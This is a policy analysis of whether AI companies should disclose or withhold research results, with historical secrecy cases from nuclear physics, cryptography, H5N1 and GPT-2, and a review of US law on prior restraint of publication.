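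In the AI newsletter *Import AI 468*, Clark takes the lesson to be "trust, but verify", and compares it with nuclear arms control. Clark concludes that companies will need to share information about the state of their AI development, and that others will need tools to check it. This is a reasonable long-term aim, though a small improvement in monitoring might not help if the companies only partly trust each other. In the model, a company also only needs to know whether its rival has stopped, which it could learn without seeing any research results.

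### Giving rivals the use of internal models

A 2026 proposal called internal model transparency goes much further than letting competitors see progress. Once a company started using a model internally, it would have to offer it to researchers at rival companies. The aim is to discourage companies from automating AI research. A company that builds an excellent AI researcher can use it to improve all its other products, so its rivals feel they must build one too. If those rivals could use the same AI researcher, the company would gain much less from building it.

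Whether the rule changes a company's decision to build a model depends on whether revenue from customers would cover the cost. If a stronger coding model cost $2 billion to develop, brought in $1.5 billion from customers, and gave its developer another $1 billion of advantage in research, the developer would build it. If the rule gave rivals the same help with their research, that $1 billion would largely disappear, and the model would no longer be worth building. But if customers would pay $3 billion, the developer would build it with or without the rule. This is a serious weakness in the proposal, as its supporters admit, because coding models already earn AI companies a great deal.

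They also accept that the rule would probably speed up AI progress at first, by helping companies that had fallen behind. Those companies would then be extra parties to any later agreement. A regulator would have to stop developers from offering rivals a weakened version or charging them an absurd price. If the rule covered only American companies, Chinese ones could keep automating research by themselves.

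Under the formula from *Racing to the Precipice*, sharing a model would lower safety by shrinking the leader's lead (Δ), but raise it by making losing less harmful (e). If Δ fell from 0.4 to 0.2 while e fell from 1 to 0.4, the leader's safety would rise from 0.4 to 0.5. If e fell only to 0.8, safety would drop to 0.25. Nobody knows which case is closer to the truth.

A broader plan from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, would require companies to publish every new algorithm immediately. Its supporters think this would reduce the reward for racing and help everyone work on alignment. The plan is meant to operate under an international agreement that also controls data centres and training. Without those controls, publication would mainly give every developer the best methods.

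### OpenAI publishes its loss curve

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's record of pretraining loss. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) wrote that this "gives competitors a clearer picture of where we stand", but he judged the need for shared safety measures across the industry more important. He had earlier said he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common until companies had shared safety standards, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed*.

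OpenAI reports loss as log-perplexity, where lower figures mean better predictions. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), OpenAI's figures were about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4, and 0.76 for a model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, GPT-3.5's average uncertainty was equivalent to choosing among about 2.7 equally likely tokens, and the mathematics model's to choosing among about 2.1. OpenAI expects further major abilities at around 0.68 to 0.7.

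The testing group METR analysed the figures two days later, fitting two straight lines to the data (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and then by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. An improvement of 0.05 would take more than two years at the earlier rate and about four months at the later one.

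The lines show how fast loss fell but not why. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), gw objected that OpenAI had struggled to scale up pretraining for two years, and may then have fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research at once. If so, the jump is partly a recovery and the rate might not last. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) also mentions a concern that the shape of the curve comes from how OpenAI measured it, but expresses doubt about this. OpenAI acknowledges that it had little unseen text to test on.

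Competitors still learned that OpenAI's pretraining is improving quickly again and that the company has an internal model better than GPT-6.2. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) welcomed the figures as rare confirmation from a closed company that pretraining still produces worthwhile gains. A developer that had been unsure whether to spend more on it now has a reason to do so, much as GPT-3 gave Google and DeepMind a reason to build larger models. Companies with good loss curves of their own would have been less surprised.

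But competitors could learn only how fast OpenAI was moving from the figures. They couldn't work out how far ahead or behind they were, which *Racing to the Precipice* calls Δ. OpenAI tested its models on private code that other companies can't use to test theirs. Models also divide text into tokens in different ways, which changes the scores.

Loss also doesn't reflect a large part of what makes a model capable. Lorica (2026) points out in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of ability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning, which happens after pretraining. A rival that judged o3 by its pretraining loss alone would have seriously underestimated it.

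### Anthropic's reply

Anthropic responded to OpenAI's post twelve days later, on 4 December. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, published the company's own loss curve and said he was eager to work on shared measures. He agreed that companies must avoid letting AI improve itself without human oversight, but he saw three drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. One is that such a limit would leave out reinforcement learning. Companies held back on pretraining would have a reason to do more reinforcement learning, which brings its own alignment problems.

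So one company's disclosure led to another's, which is encouraging if you hope companies will respond to each other's restraint, but it is weak evidence that they would also slow down together. A company gives up much less by publishing a curve than by delaying a model, and the theory of stopping second suggests that companies might be willing to exchange information while each waits for the other to stop first.

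In September Anthropic had also published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much AI research AI systems do, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. The company was more protective of detailed evidence. In November METR assessed how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic let METR share its highest-level conclusions about risk but removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the information "could accelerate other AI developers".

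Anthropic seems willing to show how far along it is, but reluctant to share anything that might help others catch up. Outsiders can't tell how much of the removed evidence would have helped a competitor, although METR could see it and say that it was missing.

The effect of these disclosures on competition is still unknown. By early December only two weeks had passed since OpenAI's post, and companies do not announce when they move computing power to pretraining or shorten a safety test. Even if a rival sped up, it might have been reacting to OpenAI's released models, which anyone could try. If Kokotajlo is right that companies already race about as hard as they can, the figures could have made very little difference. A better test would compare several companies' internal spending and safety-testing times before and after the disclosure, but evaluators would need access to all of them.

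### Using the measurements to set a limit

Pachocki wanted the figures to support pacing, or limits on how fast developers make AI more capable. Companies would agree on a level of loss, along with other measures, and promise not to go beyond it until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. Competition law might complicate such a promise between rivals.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, support the idea but expect companies to find ways round it. For example, a model trained never to produce the letter Z could be extremely capable and still have infinite perplexity on ordinary text, the worst possible score, because it would give zero probability to a letter that does occur. An auditor would notice that trick, but subtler ones probably exist, so they think competent auditors would have to read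 the training code and data.

They expect that an outside body could easily make one test set for all the companies, which would solve the problem of comparing scores. But that body could also tell each company exactly how close its rivals were, and this information is dangerous in a highly decisive race. It could avoid the danger by keeping the scores private and reporting only whether each company was within the limit, since companies trying to stop together need to know little more than that.

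A second problem is that companies could keep finding better training methods while a limit held, without using them at full scale. If methods kept improving threefold a year, as earlier estimates suggest, then by the end of a two-year limit companies could train an equally capable model with a ninth of the computing power. A company that broke the agreement could then advance very suddenly, and others could do the same if the methods leaked. Larsen and colleagues would therefore prefer to limit research on training algorithms as well.

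This makes secrecy about methods more useful under a pacing agreement than without one. Publishing the unused methods would give them to developers who hadn't signed, and would make it harder for those who had to keep to the limit. But the agreement would also require companies to be more open about how capable their models were. Supporters of pacing therefore have good reason to treat the two kinds of disclosure differently.

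### When rivals can learn from each other

The three race models leave out this kind of learning. In the first two, each competitor's capability is fixed before the race begins. In Fudenberg and Koh's, both companies advance at the same speed regardless of what they know. In all three models, nobody gets better at building AI by reading a rival's paper, and no new competitor joins after hearing of a success.

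The first effect makes publication look dangerous in the earlier example, where the leader had a capability of 1.4, its rival had 1.0, and e was 1. Suppose the leader publishes a method that raises its rival to 1.3. The lead shrinks from 0.4 to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls with it, and the chance of disaster rises from 60% to 90%. The harm would be smaller in a less decisive race. Publishing a safety method could lower the chance of disaster if it let both companies take precautions without losing as much speed.

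Other work suggests that the effect of sharing discoveries depends on the conditions attached. *The IAEA Solution* models a leader that shares some of its discoveries with a competitor in exchange for a promise not to pursue one kind of technology. This sometimes reduces the danger for both. The deal depends on the leader being able to withhold discoveries if the competitor breaks its promise, which the leader could not do once it had published them. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile competitor that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up with the leader. Publishing methods that help it catch up could therefore lead it to use that technology.

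Under their assumptions, the models support letting competitors see one another's positions when luck still plays a large part in who wins, or when companies want to stop and can quickly confirm that others have stopped. When small advantages decide a close race, the same knowledge can make companies less careful. None of the models shows that publishing methods is safe.

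## How earlier attempts to withhold research turned out

In the race models, developers either know about each other's work or they don't. In practice, someone has to withhold the information and persuade others to do the same. Nuclear physicists, the US National Security Agency, a biosecurity panel and OpenAI have all tried this, and we can now estimate how much time each gained.

### The attempt to keep fission secret in 1939

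Early in 1939 physicists learned that a uranium nucleus splits, or fissions, when a neutron hits it. If each split released two or more new neutrons, these could split more nuclei, starting a chain reaction that might drive a power station or a bomb. Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist who had escaped the Nazis and was living in New York, had worried about such a reaction since 1933. In *Scientists with a secret*, Weart uses the physicists' letters and later interviews to reconstruct what Szilard did.

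On 2 February Szilard wrote to Frédéric Joliot in Paris, whose team was likely to look for the neutrons. He said he would cable if American physicists agreed to withhold their results. Two days later Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, also wrote to Joliot. Fermi mentioned his work on fission but not secrecy. No cable came, so in March Joliot's team reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

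Szilard and Fermi had found the same thing. Fermi thought publication was basic to scientific morality, but when Szilard and another colleague outvoted him, he asked the *Physical Review* to delay their papers. Szilard's friends then recruited leading British physicists, a rival group in Washington and the editor of the *Physical Review*, who saw nearly every important physics paper in the United States, to a plan for withholding papers. Authors would still send their papers to journals to establish who was first, but the journals would not print them. Laboratories in the United States, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange copies privately.

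Joliot and his two collaborators refused. They believed in open science and doubted that everyone would keep such an unusual promise. As far as they knew, the proposal came from two refugees with little standing. If others published first, the team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power. They also expected private copies to reach Germany and the Soviet Union. A mistaken American press release made them less willing to agree by reporting that the Washington group had already announced the key result, when it had seen a different and harmless effect. The French cabled that the proposal was very reasonable but "comes too late".

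On 22 April *Nature* published the French team's estimate that each fission released three to four neutrons (the true figure is about 2.5). The British physicist George Thomson then warned his government, and German physicists sent two separate letters to their own. Both countries started official research. Szilard's campaign had delayed the American papers by a few weeks but had not delayed the French ones.

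The paper contained no design for a reactor or a bomb, but it convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility, and governments that had not been in the race joined it. This is better evidence than the GPT-3 case that published results attract competitors.

### How American physicists came to censor themselves

After war broke out in September 1939, scientists in Britain, France and Germany stopped publishing on fission, but Americans mostly continued. A government committee on uranium left the decision to the physicists, even after Szilard suggested paying young researchers extra to make up for the papers they could not publish.

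Szilard persuaded people one at a time to withhold their research. In February 1940 he held back his own paper on how to build a reactor. That spring Columbia asked Fermi to keep quiet about a measurement of carbon, and Louis Turner of Princeton agreed to delay a paper predicting that a reactor would turn ordinary uranium into a new element, now called plutonium, that would be suitable for bombs. But on 15 June the *Physical Review* printed a letter from two Berkeley physicists who had observed the first step of Turner's process without noticing its connection to weapons.

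Protests from scientists as far away as Britain helped Gregory Breit, a physicist at Wisconsin, set up a general scheme. Journal editors agreed to send fission papers to a committee that Breit chaired. It cleared harmless papers for publication and showed the rest only to a limited number of researchers. Breit expected to publish the withheld papers eventually, with their original dates and an acknowledgement of the authors' public spirit. Within weeks the scheme covered all American fission research, though no law enforced it. The fall of France had changed people's minds. One leading physicist told Breit that he would have opposed the idea six months earlier.

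Weart thinks Turner's paper could have given the Germans an essential clue. It might have, but Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker, a physicist in the German programme, was only about two months behind Turner. In July 1940 he told the German army that a reactor could produce a new element for use as an explosive.

### Whether the graphite secret held Germany back

Fermi's withheld measurement of how carbon absorbs neutrons is the usual example of secrecy that worked. A reactor needs a moderator, a material that slows neutrons down without absorbing many of them. Fermi and a student had found that carbon absorbs very few, so graphite, a form of carbon, might work. German physicists measured much higher absorption and chose heavy water instead, but never had enough of it. Weart suggests that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and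 Scher, 2025) considers nuclear secrecy as a precedent for classifying AI research and quotes an official American history that takes a similar view.

Park, Herzele and Koeth (2024) disagree, based on the German reports they re-examine in *Myths of Nuclear Graphite in World War II, with Original Translations*. Physicists measure neutron absorption in millibarns, and a lower number is better for a reactor. In January 1941 Walther Bothe measured 9.2 for the purest graphite Germany made in quantity. He burned some of it, found that the ash accounted for 1.7, and concluded that carbon itself absorbed 7.5. A colleague had calculated that a reactor could not work above 7.8, so with a possible error of 1 either way, carbon looked hopeless. Fermi's secret figure was 3.0, and the modern one is about 3.15.

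If Bothe had seen Fermi's figure, he might have suspected that his graphite was impure. But within three months another German physicist, Wilhelm Hanle, found that it contained traces of boron, which absorbs neutrons very strongly and had mostly escaped when Bothe burned the sample. The German army's review of February 1942 mentioned the boron but still rejected graphite, in the belief that nobody could make it purer in practice.

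They were probably right about Germany. The best graphite came from petroleum coke, and Germany's supplies from America had stopped in January 1940. German steelmakers were also very short of coke. By Park and colleagues' corrected figures, the German graphite had impurities equivalent to 6.6 parts per million of boron, compared with 1.4 for the graphite made specially for the first American reactor. The Americans succeeded largely because they found an exceptionally pure coke from a Pennsylvania oil company and gave the work the highest wartime priority.

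German physicists were already checking commercial graphites for boron in March 1940. If Fermi had published that spring, they might have found boron in their purest graphite sooner than Hanle did, but they had already lost their supply of good coke. Secrecy therefore seems to have caused little or none of the German delay. It remains possible that an encouraging American result would have brought the German project more support before the army made its decision.

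### What the silence told Soviet physicists

Breit's committee kept American papers from foreign readers, but foreign physicists could see that the papers had stopped. Georgy Flerov, a young Soviet physicist, had helped discover in 1940 that uranium sometimes splits without being hit by a neutron. In early 1942, while serving in the armed forces, he found that American journals no longer published new nuclear physics. He correctly concluded that the Americans had a secret project, according to a 1995 review of David Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* in The New York Review of Books. In April he wrote to Stalin, urging him to restart Soviet nuclear research.

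Flerov's letter may have had little effect, although people often tell this as the story of how secrecy revealed the bomb project. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Georgy Flerov* notes that Stalin may never have seen it. In October 1941, Soviet spies had also obtained a British report concluding that a bomb was feasible. In the museum's *David Holloway's Interview*, Holloway explains that the Soviet government did nothing with the report at first, partly because the head of the secret police suspected a trap and partly because the German army was approaching Moscow. Stalin separately received intelligence about German research. On 28 September 1942, he ordered work to resume.

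Flerov may not have been the only one to notice the American silence. JF Ptak Science Books, a bookseller's blog, quotes a later Soviet account that the lack of any American response to Flerov's 1940 discovery helped convince the Soviets that the Americans were building a bomb. The claim is third-hand, but it describes a different kind of clue, the absence of a reply. Censors who stop papers from appearing can't easily supply the replies and citations that other scientists expect.

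Soviet physicists had also learned from work that Western scientists published before they began withholding research. Rudolf Peierls, who worked in Britain, had published a method for calculating critical mass, the amount of material a bomb needs. Two Soviet physicists used it in 1941 to calculate a critical mass of about 10 kilograms. Peierls later wrote that he had wondered whether to publish the paper.

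After the war, the Soviet Union had detailed plans from spies but hardly any uranium, and it could not use the plans until it had found and mined enough. Its first reactor started in December 1946, four years after the American one. Holloway reports that the project's scientific head thought finding 100 tons of uranium oxide in Germany had saved a year on that reactor alone.

### Cryptography and the voluntary review scheme

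Cryptography research, unlike nuclear research, required no special materials. Anyone who understood a paper on codes could use it with an ordinary computer, or at least check it with a pencil. For decades, governments had done most of the serious research in secret. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford published the idea of public-key cryptography, which lets two people communicate secretly without first sharing a key. The next year, Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at MIT developed a practical version, RSA.

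In July 1977 an employee of the National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the American government, wrote to the engineers' association organising a conference where cryptography research would be presented. He warned that discussing this research with foreigners might break the rules on arms exports. He wrote as a private member of the association, and a Senate committee later found that he had acted on his own initiative. Researchers at MIT stopped posting copies of their RSA paper for several months. Martin Hellman of Stanford went ahead at the conference that October. He presented two students' work himself because Stanford's lawyers thought the students would be more vulnerable if prosecuted. The RSA paper appeared in a journal in February 1978.

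That year the government also imposed secrecy orders on two inventors who had applied for patents on encryption devices, but it withdrew both after they complained publicly. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, then looked for an arrangement that researchers would accept. In 1981 a study group set up by the American Council on Education recommended that researchers voluntarily send their papers to the NSA before publication. The agency could ask for changes, but authors could refuse. The computer scientist George Davida, who was a member of the group and had been one of the two inventors, voted against even this voluntary scheme.

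Some researchers took part in the scheme, and the NSA asked for few changes. Meanwhile public cryptography grew quickly. Researchers held the first of the annual Crypto conferences in 1981 and founded an international association the following year. The scheme does not seem to have delayed any important public result for long. In 1989 Xerox agreed not to publish a paper by Ralph Merkle on new ciphers after the NSA objected, but Merkle had already sent it to an outside reviewer. A copy reached the activist John Gilmore, who posted it on the internet.

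Other cryptographic secrets lasted much longer. In 1973, Clifford Cocks, a mathematician at GCHQ, the British counterpart of the NSA, worked out essentially the same method as RSA. The British government kept this secret until 1997, although the MIT team had found the method independently less than four years after Cocks.

In 1974, IBM researchers discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, now called differential cryptanalysis, which tracks how small changes in a message affect the coded version. They used it to strengthen the cipher that became the American government's standard, and kept the technique secret at the NSA's request. Outsiders discovered it independently and published it around 1990, some 16 years later.

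Very few people knew about IBM's discovery, none of them needed to publish it, and almost nobody outside government was working on similar problems in 1974. Even so, outsiders could see that IBM would not explain parts of its design. Many suspected the NSA had planted a weakness, which gave them a reason to study the cipher closely.

Judging by both experiences, an AI company can probably hide a training method for some time if few employees know it and nothing suggests that it exists. Asking thousands of independent researchers to submit their papers for review is much less likely to work, especially when they can post their work online the same day.

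### Two papers on bird flu

H5N1 is a type of bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those known to have caught it. That year two research groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, produced versions that could spread through the air between ferrets, which catch and pass on flu in much the same way as people. Fouchier submitted his paper to *Science*, and Kawaoka sent his to *Nature*.

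In December the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a panel that advises the US government, recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions without the details needed to repeat the work. In AI terms, this is result disclosure without method disclosure. The board could not enforce its recommendation. The editors were willing to wait, but they wanted public-health researchers to have a way to get the missing details, which included the mutations to look for in wild viruses.

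Nobody managed to set up a system for sharing the details only with selected people. Officials would have had to decide who qualified in dozens of countries, then trust all of them to keep the details private. In February 2012 a meeting held by the World Health Organization favoured publishing both bird flu papers in full after a delay. The American panel saw revised versions in March and changed its advice to support publication, unanimously for Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 for Fouchier's. The revisions made it clearer that Fouchier's virus had not killed the ferrets that caught it through the air. The panel also concluded that the information could help with surveillance and that restricting it to selected people was not practical.

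Fouchier then had to get an export licence from the Dutch government, which he did under protest. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May, about four and a half months after the panel's original advice, and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, about six months after it.

Much was already public by then. Fouchier had described his experiments at a conference in Malta in September 2011, and reporters had since written that a handful of mutations was enough. The argument over whether to publish gave the work far more publicity than most virology papers get. A hostile reader would have learned from the news that the result was possible and roughly how the scientists had achieved it, but would still have needed virus samples, a secure laboratory and skilled staff.

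The researchers delayed the science for longer by pausing their experiments. In January 2012 the leading flu laboratories agreed to stop this type of experiment for 60 days, but the pause lasted a year. Few laboratories could do the work, they knew one another, and most depended on a small number of public funders. This suggests that stopping research can be easier than censoring it when only a few places can do it. A similar pause among frontier AI companies would need a way to check that they were complying, since they could continue in private.

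### The staged release of GPT-2

In February 2019, OpenAI experimented with limiting the release of a language model called GPT-2. It published a paper describing the model, with examples of its writing, but released only a small version with 124 million parameters. It withheld the weights of the full version, which had 1.5 billion parameters, along with the training data and training code. OpenAI said it was worried that people would use the model to produce fake news, spam and abuse. It planned to release larger versions in stages while it watched for misuse, and it gave some outside researchers early access.

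Nobody outside OpenAI had agreed to this plan, and by June a student in Munich, Connor Leahy, had trained his own version of the model and said he would release it. He changed his mind after talking to OpenAI and others, partly because he did not want to set a precedent for ignoring safety concerns. His model also turned out to be weaker than OpenAI's.

On 22 August two computer scientists from Brown University, Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, released a model of the same size that did about as well on several tests. They had adapted public code and collected similar web pages, and they estimated that the computing cost about $50,000. They argued that many other people could do the same and that researchers needed such models to learn how to detect machine-written text.

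OpenAI released the full model on 5 November, nearly nine months after announcing it. Comparable weights had become public 189 days after the announcement, so the remaining 75 days of delay made little difference to anyone who could use them. During the delay, OpenAI and its partners did some useful work, testing how convincing people found the model's text and how well software could detect it.

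In August, OpenAI concluded that coordination between developers was difficult but possible. In November it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse and hoped the experience would help others decide how to release more powerful models. Critics took the lack of misuse as a sign that the danger had been exaggerated. Supporters could answer that the delay did little harm and that OpenAI could not have known the outcome beforehand.

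When OpenAI withheld GPT-2's weights, it had already published most of the method. The leading American companies now keep both private, which should make their models slower to copy. GPT-2 is therefore a poor guide to how long their secrets would last. It is more useful as an example of what happens when a developer announces a striking result but calls it too dangerous to release, leaving capable people wondering whether they can reproduce it.

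### How the conditions compare with AI in 2026

The conditions for secrecy differed a good deal:

| What people withheld | Whose cooperation they needed | What a rival needed besides information | Delay secrecy probably gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission results, 1939 | A few laboratories in four countries | Uranium and radioactive sources | A few weeks at most |
| Fission results, 1940–42 | American physicists and journal editors | Uranium, plus heavy water or very pure graphite | Little for Germany; unclear for others |
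| Cryptography papers, from 1981 | Every researcher in the field | An ordinary computer | Almost none |
| Details of the H5N1 papers | Two research groups and two journals | Virus samples and a secure laboratory | Four and a half to six months |
| GPT-2's weights | Any group able to train a copy | About $50,000 of computing | About six months |

Most frontier AI research would stop appearing if a few organisations agreed to withhold it. OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot would account for much of it, and their managers can order staff not to publish, whereas nobody could give Joliot that order. However, a single team of three ruined the plan in 1939 by publishing. Chinese developers have as much reason as the French did to doubt a proposal from competitors who say that publication is dangerous. AI researchers also have no equivalent of the *Physical Review*, because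 companies can publish on their own websites.

Chips limit AI developers in some of the ways that uranium limited bomb programs. A developer that knows exactly how a rival trained its best model still can't copy it without a great many chips. But Barnett found that many advances in training take little computing to develop, and rivals could rediscover or test those almost as freely as a cryptographer could test a cipher. Secrecy would gain more time for findings that only show their value in very large training runs. The graphite case was similar, because learning which route worked could in principle have spared a rival an expensive mistake.

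Financial incentives made secrecy harder in the earlier cases. Joliot's team wanted funding for nuclear power, and by the 1990s American software companies wanted to sell strong encryption abroad, which helped persuade the government to drop most of its export limits. AI companies have a financial reason to keep their methods secret, and OpenAI needed nobody's agreement to keep GPT-3's weights private. But companies also have a reason to publish their results, which they use to attract customers, investors and staff. Breit could offer physicists a dated record and later credit, but that would do little for a company trying to raise money this year.

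Flerov could draw a conclusion from the silence because American physicists had been publishing until shortly before. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google already say so little about their methods that rivals would learn almost nothing from one more missing paper. But if DeepSeek or Moonshot suddenly stopped writing about one kind of training while still publishing on others, competitors would have a good idea of where to look. A government that wanted to hide a particular advance would therefore do better to restrict a whole area of research than to remove individual papers, although this would hold back far more harmless work.

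Even if a company stopped publishing entirely, it would leave other clues. Competitors can see which researchers it hires, who stops speaking at conferences and how many chips it orders. They also hear rumours, as OpenAI did in September 2026. Flerov had to search the journals himself to find what was missing, but a company today could have AI agents compare every researcher's output with the previous year's.

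## Whether governments could lawfully restrict publication

American physicists censored themselves in 1940 without a law requiring it, but a government that wanted to stop AI companies from publishing would probably need one. Most frontier companies are in the United States, where courts very rarely let officials block a publication in advance. The courts would probably allow more control over trained models than over papers.

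### Stopping a publication in advance

The First Amendment to the US Constitution bars the government from abridging freedom of speech. It does not bind private companies, so OpenAI can withhold a paper, and several companies can agree not to publish, without raising a free-speech question (competition law is a separate problem). However, the Supreme Court ruled unanimously in 2024, in a case brought by the National Rifle Association, that officials may not coerce private companies into suppressing someone else's speech. Companies could therefore challenge a "voluntary" secrecy scheme if officials had threatened them into joining.

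A prior restraint is a government order or rule that stops speech before anyone publishes it. Mark and Scher examine a possible law that would let federal agencies classify AI research, including research by private companies. They conclude that using such a law to block publication would be a classic prior restraint, which courts presume to be unconstitutional. To stop a paper, the government would have to both classify it and enforce the classification, for example by asking a judge to forbid publication.

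According to Mark and Scher, to win in court the government would have to show that publication would surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage to the country or its people. The wording comes from the Pentagon Papers case of 1971. The *New York Times* had begun publishing a Defense Department history of the Vietnam War, and the government asked the courts to stop it. The Supreme Court refused, six to three, although the documents were classified.

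The famous test comes from a separate opinion by Justice Potter Stewart, which only one other justice joined. Mark and Scher mistakenly credit it to the Court's short unsigned opinion, which held only that the government had not met its heavy burden. Later judges have used Stewart's words, but the Supreme Court has never said exactly how much proof would be enough.

### The hydrogen bomb article

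The government did win once. In 1979, a federal judge in Wisconsin, Robert Warren, ordered *The Progressive*, a small political magazine, not to publish an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. Its author, Howard Morland, had no security clearance and had pieced the design together from interviews and public sources.

Warren thought the article might help a medium-sized country develop a bomb faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys", though he did not think it would let anyone build one at home. So at least one judge has accepted faster progress by others as a reason to stop a publication. People who want to restrict AI research make much the same argument about training methods.

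But the concern in that case was faster progress towards a weapon whose effects everyone knew, and Congress had passed a law about that kind of information. Warren also gave weight to the age of the Pentagon Papers, which described past events. An AI company would point out these differences.

After about six months, another newspaper, the *Press Connection*, published a letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped its suit. So no appeals court decided whether Warren had been right, or whether the government can make a private citizen's own ideas secret. Mark and Scher note that Warren's decision does not bind other courts, and that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint because of a speculative danger, even one to human survival.

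In September 2025, they thought the lack of any demonstrated AI catastrophe would be a serious problem for the government. Better evidence of dangerous abilities would help, but the government would still have to connect the danger to a particular publication. Instructions for breaking a cipher that banks rely on might pass the test, because an attacker could use them immediately, but a paper about training models is usually several steps away from any harm.

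### Company research and academic research

Mark and Scher expect courts to protect academic AI research strongly, because courts have long defended academic freedom. They think courts would probably protect company research too, but perhaps less. American law allows more regulation of commercial speech, which mainly means advertising, than of other speech. The government can restrict truthful advertising if it has a substantial reason and the restriction reasonably fits that reason. This standard is much easier to meet than the one for prior restraints.

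Treating research papers as commercial speech, which has less legal protection, probably would not help a government much in restricting them. DeepMind's Chinchilla paper, for example, did not offer anything for sale. In 2011 the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the use of doctors' prescription records for marketing drugs, reasoning that creating and sharing information is speech. A company's name on a paper probably lowers the paper's protection only a little. A product announcement with prices and test scores is closer to an advertisement.

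A law that covered only companies would also leave university teams free to publish the same findings. If it covered universities too, the government would have to defend it where free-speech protection is strongest.

### What the Bernstein case decided

Much of the legal debate about AI goes back to a lawsuit by Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley who wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it, and learned that he would need an arms-export licence because the government treated encryption software as a weapon. During the lawsuit that followed, the department clarified in June 1995 that its rules restricted his source code and instructions but not his academic paper.

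In May 1999 a three-judge appeals panel ruled 2–1 for Bernstein. Judge Fletcher held that encryption source code, as cryptographers use it, is expression. She compared it to a mathematician's equations and called it "text intended for human understanding", according to the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press's *Federal appeals court strikes down encryption policy*. She also objected that officials could delay publication indefinitely without clear criteria.

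Mark and Scher's account of the case contains several errors. Snuffle was a method of encrypting messages, as IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice* records, but they describe it as a tool for finding security flaws. They also write that the judges denied protection to object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, but the ruling was about source code. According to the Department of Justice's *United States Seeks Rehearing of Encryption Decision* (1999), the panel also struck down the controls on other encryption products, because it could not separate them from the controls on source code.

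Mark and Scher cite the panel's opinion, but their most important omission is that Chief Judge Hug (1999) withdrew it on 30 September 1999 and ordered a larger group of judges to rehear the case. They also write that the government withdrew the case before the Supreme Court could consider it. In fact, the government had asked for the rehearing and then changed its export rules before the rehearing took place, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* recounts.

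A withdrawn opinion is a weak basis for claims about AI. Decisions from two other appeals courts, which Mark and Scher also cite, provide better support. In 2000, one court held that the First Amendment protects source code but that judges should also consider what the code does. In 2001, the other accepted that code can express ideas but still upheld restrictions on a program for copying protected DVDs. Under these rulings, the government can restrict a publication more easily the more it works as a tool and the less it explains something to people.

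### Why Congress would have to act

Federal agencies can only use powers Congress has given them. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that an agency needs clear permission from Congress before deciding a question of great economic or political importance, and in 2024 it told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of unclear laws. Mark and Scher have no doubt that AI regulation would count as important enough, given that private investment in AI exceeded $100 billion in 2024. They find no existing law that clearly lets an agency classify private AI research.

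The Defense Production Act lets a president direct scarce materials to national defence. President Biden used it in 2023 to require reports from AI developers, but it is a poor basis for keeping research secret because its purpose is to increase supply.

President Trump did not try to create such a power in his executive order of 2 June 2026 on frontier AI. According to Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026), the order calls for a voluntary framework under which developers would work with the government before releasing their models more widely. It requires no licence or clearance. An article in Just Security argues that a mandatory system without a statute behind it would have failed in court almost immediately.

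Even with a statute, an agency might act too slowly. White House officials can take up to 90 days to review a major draft rule. Public comment usually takes another 30 to 60 days, and review of the final version can take up to 90 more. Together these steps can take up to 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule or answer the comments. DeepSeek matched OpenAI's o1 in 130 days, so a rule that named a particular training technique might arrive after competitors had found it. Congress could shorten the process, and the law already has exceptions for emergencies and for military and foreign affairs.

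A broader rule would need less updating, but it would be harder to defend under the First Amendment because it would cover more harmless research. A treaty would not avoid this problem, because the Supreme Court has held that an international agreement cannot free the government from constitutional limits. The research restrictions in the draft superintelligence agreement would therefore face the same tests in the United States.

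The government may find it legally easier to ban AI research than to ban publishing it. Running a large training job is an activity, like operating a reactor, and courts usually give the government more freedom to regulate activities than descriptions of them. Mark and Scher are less confident, and warn that if judges decide the First Amendment protects AI models, they might treat an outright ban on development as a prior restraint.

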